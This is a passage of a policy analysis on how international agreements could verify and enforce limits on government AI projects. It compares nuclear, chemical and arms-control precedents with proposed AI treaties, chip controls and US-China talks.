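Inspectors had more authority in Iraq than in any other case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect alongside the IAEA. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it was already under heavy sanctions. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents about the nuclear programme.

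Iraq later refused to open its presidential sites. In February 1998, with the United States and Britain preparing to bomb, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated access to eight of them, on condition that diplomats accompany the inspectors. The visits began about a month later. The inspectors found largely empty buildings, with no documents or computers at the sites outside Baghdad.

Iraq ended cooperation with UNSCOM that October. In December the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors returned almost four years later, and American-led forces invaded a few months after that. They found none of the stockpiles that the United States had alleged. The inspections of the 1990s had worked better than Washington believed, but after such a long gap nobody outside Iraq could be sure of that.

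### North Korea

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea because its analysis suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for energy aid.

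That agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. Many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 13 years after the refused inspection, and the sanctions did not stop the programme.

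### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. Syria gave up the stockpile it declared, about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons after joining.

In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in Syria by the UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. OPCW members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote, in April 2021, but Syria still did not cooperate fully. The deadlock eased only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let OPCW teams visit suspected sites.

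### Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution refers to Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites (quoted in Saudi Gazette). Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The board did not report the finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

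The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants but also ended inspectors' access to them. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but can't check. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. Iran abandoned the agreement after UN sanctions returned later that month.

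A second war began on 28 February 2026. The agency's only inspections in the most recent quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The Security Council met on 27 October to discuss the board's referral. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

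Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The argument is convenient for a government that was already withholding answers before the first strike, but it has some merit, because a record of which halls survived would help anyone planning the next attack. A government with a classified data centre would have the same concern.

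### Five agreements compared

In a separate set of case studies, *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (2024), Wasil and colleagues looked at how five security agreements dealt with suspected breaches:

| Agreement | Breach or dispute | What its own institutions could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Iran's secret programme, exposed in 2002 | Inspect and report to the Security Council | Sanctions, then a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018 |
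| START treaties | Russia's refusal of inspections under New START | Discuss it in a joint commission that decides by consensus | Russia suspended the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria's use of chemical weapons | Suspend rights, recommend sanctions, report to the Council | Suspension, and Russian vetoes in the Council |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Russia's blocking of updates to the control lists | Nothing without consensus, and no way to expel a member | Other members set their own export controls |
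| Biological Weapons Convention | The Soviet weapons programme | Nothing, since it has no inspectorate | Defectors exposed the programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that enforcement often depends on outside bodies, and that this dependence can end in political deadlock. They ask which actions an AI institution should be able to take on its own. Their comparison covers only one or two cases per agreement, so it can't show how often enforcement fails. The Wassenaar case is the most useful for AI because governments that controlled important technology acted without waiting for a consensus that Russia could block.

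### What a delay would cost

Nuclear diplomacy is slow, but building a bomb is slow too. North Korea needed years to get from its refusal to its first test. A state with a large data centre could break an AI treaty much faster. The government site in the earlier chip account, with 115,000 chips, would need only about 25 days to pass 10^26 operations. The table compares that with delays from existing agreements:

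| Delay | Length | Operations that 115,000 chips could perform |
|---|---|---|
| From notice to entry in a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 5 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| Notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 90 days | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Notice for leaving START I | About 180 days | 7.2 × 10^26 |
| From the board's finding on Iran to the referral | 454 days | 1.8 × 10^27 |

Weights also make a breach harder to reverse. UNSCOM could destroy Iraqi missiles and know that they were gone. A link carrying 100 billion bits a second could copy a two-terabyte model in under three minutes. A state that delayed inspectors for an afternoon could send a copy elsewhere, delete the original and then let them in. Even if it later surrendered the model, nobody could prove that it had handed over every copy.

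### Withdrawal clauses

A government can also leave a treaty lawfully. Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party usually decides for itself whether they have. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both require about three months' notice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, requires 12 months. A party that is fighting an armed conflict remains bound by that treaty until the conflict ends.

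A state that withdraws is still bound by the agreement during the notice period, so inspections should continue. If it keeps inspectors out anyway, as North Korea did, it could finish several training runs before its withdrawal takes effect.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an agreement that limits training compute. The period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre. The fastest such project took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the site opened. If every state capable of frontier development had joined, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

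*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would make withdrawal much harder. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Unlike Finke's clause, this addresses the danger that remains after a state leaves. But a government that wants to leave in order to build a forbidden model has no reason to give up its chips first, so the other members would need some way to make it comply.

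### Automatic consequences

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure, known as snapback, for getting around the Security Council veto. If a government in the deal complained of a serious breach, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto of that vote would therefore bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

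An AI treaty could do something similar. If a state kept inspectors out for more than 72 hours, for example, agreed penalties would start unless the members voted to stop them.

The main objection to automatic penalties is that governments still have to enforce them. Russia and China reject the restored UN sanctions on Iran. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a plan to keep a panel of UN experts monitoring the sanctions, although 11 Security Council members voted in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the resolution behind the sanctions had expired in October 2025. Iran's abandonment of the Cairo agreement also suggests that a penalty can make inspectors lose access they were about to regain.

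The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on short deadlines. A state accused of a breach would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to send them. But that decision would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

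Even five days could be enough time to exceed the draft's limit on training runs. The draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, and the defence ministry with 12,000 chips in the earlier example could reach that total in about two and a half days.

### Cutting off chips

Governments that control the supply of AI chips could agree to stop all shipments to a state as soon as it refused an inspection. They would need the cooperation of only the few countries where the chips are made, above all Taiwan, and would not need Security Council approval. The threat would be strong against a country that has to import its chips.

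However, an embargo would not affect chips the state already has, and running 115,000 of them for a month is enough for a very large training run. An embargo would also be weakest against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Huawei makes its own. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States.

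Scher and colleagues describe two ways to disable chips that are already installed. New chips could contain locks that stop them working unless several governments regularly renew their approval, or the United States and China could put switches in each other's data centres that shut them down permanently. If each approval lasted a week, the 115,000 chips could perform at most about 2.8 × 10^25 operations after the other governments stopped renewing it.

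The objection to both is that a rival could turn off a country's computers during a war or a trade dispute, and a hacker might learn to do it too. A defence ministry would be especially unlikely to accept this for its own machines. A state that makes its own chips could also leave the locks out.

### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence without a treaty. It argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. The threat would also give rivals leverage to demand inspections, since a state that wanted to avoid attack could admit inspectors to show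 that its project was harmless.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular. Rivals have to know that a state has crossed a line before they can credibly punish it, but they may need inspections to find out, and the threat of punishment is supposed to secure those inspections. The line is also unclear because AI takes over research gradually. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restart from a saved checkpoint, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

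For deterrence to work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), projects would also have to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but vulnerable enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. A weapons laboratory on a closed network, however, is designed to keep everyone out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if hackers cannot get in, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, with a risk of nuclear escalation.

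Supporters reply that the incentive to sabotage exists whether or not anyone endorses it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole control of superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so those rivals have strong reasons to threaten its project. This is a good reason to expect such threats, but it does not mean they would reliably persuade a state to admit inspectors.

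MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see more easily. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also allows members to use force as a last resort, including against a state that has left, and asks other members not to retaliate. It bases this on the right of self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises "if an armed attack occurs". Few governments would accept that a training run is an armed attack.

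The strikes on Iran did enormous damage to its enrichment plants, but 17 months later inspectors could not account for the uranium. Bombing a data centre could turn out even worse, because it would destroy the chips and the logs while a copy of the model might already be running in another building.

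## Which oversight arrangements states might accept

Rival governments often spend heavily on weapons that leave neither safer, yet they rarely agree to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman suggest this is because an inspection open enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to help its rival attack. A government deciding whether to open a classified AI project to inspection has the same problem.

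### The transparency trade-off

A state that can't check whether its rival is keeping a limit will probably assume the worst and keep arming, so some access is necessary. But everything inspectors see also tells them something about the host's strengths and weaknesses. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement is possible only if:

least access that proves compliance ≤ most access the host can safely allow

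Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's fears about access were partly justified. Its officials had long complained that the UN's inspectors were spies, and in January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US agents had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

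The access inspectors need depends mainly on what the state has promised. They can check a cap on chips just by counting racks, which reveals little more that would help an attacker because rivals can already see a large data centre from space. Checking a ban on tuning models for weapons design requires a person or a machine to read the training data, which few security services would permit.

How much access a state can safely give inspectors depends on what it fears. The United States and China both have nuclear forces meant to survive a first strike, so revealing the floor plan of a data centre would not threaten either country's survival. Theft of model weights is probably the greater worry, because an inspector who copied them would leave with the product of years of work. The country in the lead has more to lose from theft, while the country behind may not want inspectors to learn how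 far behind it is.

Better technology could reduce the access that inspectors need, and governments might then accept rules on training. Harack and colleagues think verification requires five years of serious effort, which gives a rough idea of when that might happen. Rival states could do some of this work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies research on verification and shared protocols as comparatively suitable for cooperation between hostile states.

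Coe and Vaynman's theory leaves out many political factors. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspections for decades, then accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, although they still had much the same weapons to hide. A change of leadership or a serious accident could change what a government considers safe to show.

### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States have so far chosen arrangements that require almost no access. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon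 as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The published wording on the U.S.-China AI talks gives few details. In the White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

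The incident channel could cover governments' own projects, since neither side's wording limits it to companies. But no published rule requires a ministry to use it. The dialogue is also part of trade consultations, and trade officials can't order a weapons laboratory to report an accident. The planned military memorandum would involve people who can, but it concerns crises between armed forces and may not mention AI.

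On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those practices could help any laboratory, but a rule tied to release would not cover classified models, and neither would the MONITOR Act.

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, described a more ambitious agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It listed common definitions of serious risk, rules on what each side must report and how quickly, consequences for failing to report, and a voice for more countries. The incident channel lacks these details. However, a commentary is weaker evidence of Beijing's position than an official proposal.

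Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. The official Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes nothing that specific. It says Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation.

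It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as due that month, and by early December neither government appeared to have published results from one.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike most AI safety rules, this understanding clearly applies to governments. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, so a ministry could train a dangerous model, tune it for hacking and leave it untested without violating the understanding.

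The understanding is also vague. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and a covert hacking operation might count as the first but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the understanding. By contrast, both governments published the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

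Rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that such competition makes safety talks vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification.

Despite these disputes, states may accept limited exchanges of information because these don't require access to each other's projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, recommends limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. A government could use a rival's test on its own secret model without telling anyone the result. That would make the model safer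 if the government acted on what it found, but other countries would have no evidence that it had.

### The statement by 21 countries

A larger group of governments has asked for much more. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. Signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

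The testing requirement applies to AI companies. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members would consider creating a body to set standards and verify compliance. The body would also convene states when AI passed agreed capability thresholds. Its mandate could in principle cover state laboratories, but the 21 governments have not committed to opening their own.

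The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. At least four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are therefore missing, aside from any influence France has through the European Commission. The countries that signed could still create a body on their own, agree on tests and make passing them a condition for selling models in their markets. That would affect American and Chinese companies, but it would not give anyone the right to enter government laboratories such as Los Alamos.

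The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said Britain wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency of the G20. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum than the group of 21 for negotiating over state projects. The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could block a text it thought went too far.

### Proposals for treaties and agencies

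Researchers have designed arrangements that range from a telephone line to a ban on most frontier training.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that reinforce one another. National regulators would check large training runs, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor their work. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without an approved regulatory system from importing advanced chips. It would begin with a chip registry and move on to random audits. The United States and its allies would also run a joint frontier project with companies.

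Belfield's plan depends on control of the chip supply, which is unusually concentrated. Each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But like any chip embargo, the agreement would have little force against the United States or China.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews recent proposals and recommends a treaty requiring audits of any project above a compute threshold. The audits would cover the project's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This arrangement is difficult to apply to state projects because the institutes are themselves government bodies. A president who wanted a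 weapons laboratory to finish a training run could tell the national institute not to interfere.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better training methods and initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

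The choice of threshold largely decides whether a state laboratory is affected. Under the earlier assumptions, Venado could perform about 8.8 × 10^24 operations in a 100-day run. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 would leave that run alone, while Scher and colleagues' draft would ban it. The defence ministry in the earlier example, with 12,000 chips, would reach the draft's approval threshold very quickly:

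10^22 ÷ (12,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2,100 seconds, or about 35 minutes

Almost any serious training at the ministry would therefore need permission from a coalition that included its main rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks, including giving up the American lead and possibly leaking sensitive information during verification. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

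In a more cautious joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers explore how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways to develop verification tools that both sides trust. They present this as preparation for later agreements and say that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussions with the authorities. It is encouraging that experts from both countries could agree on a text, although it doesn't bind either government.

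*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, addresses the military most directly. It proposes a coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups. The group would adapt existing defence channels, including the telephone link between the two defence ministries, and review incidents after they happen.

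| Proposal | Who inspects | Military projects | What is checked | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National regulators, monitored by an international agency | Not the focus, which is five to ten large companies | Regulation, training runs and chips | A state that can do without imported chips |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | National AI safety institutes | Included if the threshold applies to every owner | Models, security and management | A state that controls its own institute |
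| Scher and colleagues | A coalition, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Included, because the limits apply to all large clusters | Chips, training runs and research | The United States or China, through the council |
| Shih and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Depends on what the two governments promise | Specific claims about compliance | Either government |
| IAPS | Nobody | Included through military subgroups | Nothing; the two sides share information | Either government |

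The least demanding proposals are the closest to what the United States and China have already accepted. Adding military officers to the incident channel would be a small step because no inspector would enter a laboratory. Scher and colleagues' draft would give much better protection if it worked, but both countries would have to open everything at once. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that builds up to the full agreement, and the history of nuclear inspections suggests that stages would be the only realistic way to reach it.

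### Nuclear comparisons and the problem of leadership

Most of these proposals borrow from the nuclear system, and critics doubt that the comparison holds. They point to the differences between chips and plutonium, and to the United States' role in making the nuclear system work. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the system's wide membership to American leadership. US officials persuaded, rewarded and pressured other governments until they joined.

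Gibbons's history raises the question of who would persuade the United States to accept oversight of AI, since no country has as much influence over Washington as Washington had over its allies in the 1970s. Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China could lead together and would probably attract nearly all other states. Other states might plausibly follow, but this assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to restrain themselves, which is the hardest part.

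The nuclear comparison is still useful for more limited purposes. Negotiators can copy a rule for choosing server racks at random for inspection, or a duty to warn of accidents, without assuming that AI resembles uranium or that one country can organise the rest of the world. Treaties between the superpowers are a better source for such methods than the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole, which lets the nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

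### Giving up a powerful weapon

Another objection is that great powers give up a powerful weapon only when they have something to replace it. For example, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the superpowers' land-based missiles of that range, but both countries kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft. If frontier AI becomes decisive in war, it would have no obvious substitute, so a government might refuse any limit on it.

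The objection is much stronger against a ban than against oversight. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, then the strongest weapons at sea, but each kept a fleet. An AI agreement could similarly let governments keep the models they have. Even Scher and colleagues would allow continued use of current AI, though their draft sets a low limit on training. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would permit.

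Governments also have a selfish reason to test their own models for safety, because a system that its operators can't control is a poor weapon. But this gives them no reason to show the results to a rival. The Washington Naval Treaty also suggests that agreed limits on weapons may not last. Competition moved to cruisers, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

### Limiting the leaders or limiting the spread

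Some critics think non-proliferation is the wrong approach because it aims to stop a technology from spreading, while the most dangerous AI projects probably belong to the countries that are already ahead. Belfield's chip agreement would mainly restrict countries without frontier AI, and those countries could reasonably ask why they should accept inspectors when the American and Chinese militaries do not. Copying a model is also far easier than copying an enrichment plant, so restrictions on the spread of AI may not last.

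Arms control between the leading states would suit state projects better because it puts the obligations on the states with the most capable systems. Safety regulation, as in aviation, would suit the models that companies sell. Non-proliferation still has a role in either approach. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both would last perhaps a couple of years before another country did. These estimates are rough, but if they are close, the United States and China would quickly want controls on everyone else's chips after limiting their own training, to make sure that no third country was catching up.

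### Building one project together

Governments could also avoid inspecting rival projects by replacing them with a shared one. In March 1946, before the IAEA existed, the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the US government concluded that inspections alone could not make national atomic programmes safe. It proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Because no country would be allowed its own enrichment plant, inspectors would not have to judge what such a plant was for.

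Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations that June, with added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the United States wanted controls in place before it gave them up. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A shared AI project would face the same dispute over which state hands over its model weights first, and the dispute would be worse because a state could easily keep a copy.

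Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than projects run by one company or one state. Belfield also argues from cost, projecting that the largest training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10^29 operations, tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, which only the richest companies and states could afford. Companies are still paying for the largest sites, so cost has not yet forced governments to pool their money.

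Belfield's version would at first include only the United States and its allies, and would leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase. An allied project could reduce the number of laboratories that need checking and let the partners monitor one another. But China would see it as a larger American project, and would have as much reason as before to demand inspections or build a competitor.

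China, Russia and the United States share one large scientific project, the ITER experimental fusion reactor in France, where members contribute parts and share the results. ITER's designers don't expect it to give any member a sudden military advantage, which makes sharing much easier. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created in the 1970s, is a more worrying precedent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A joint AI laboratory would employ people from many countries, any of whom could take a copy of the weights to another government.

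The members could divide control of the weights, for example by encrypting them so that at least five of seven governments would have to cooperate to decrypt them. This would protect the stored file, but the computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, so insiders would still need close supervision. The laboratory would also need an inspector who did not answer to its director. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so without such an inspector a joint project could be as hard to hold to account as one run by a single government.

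A joint laboratory might not build a safe model. Scher and colleagues reject the idea because, they argue, nobody knows how to make superhuman AI reliably pursue human values, and an international body wouldn't know either. A joint laboratory might move more slowly because its members had no rival to beat, but only if they trusted one another not to run a second project at home. They would still have to look for hidden data centres, but the rule would be simpler to apply because any large training run outside the shared site would be a breach, whatever its purpose.
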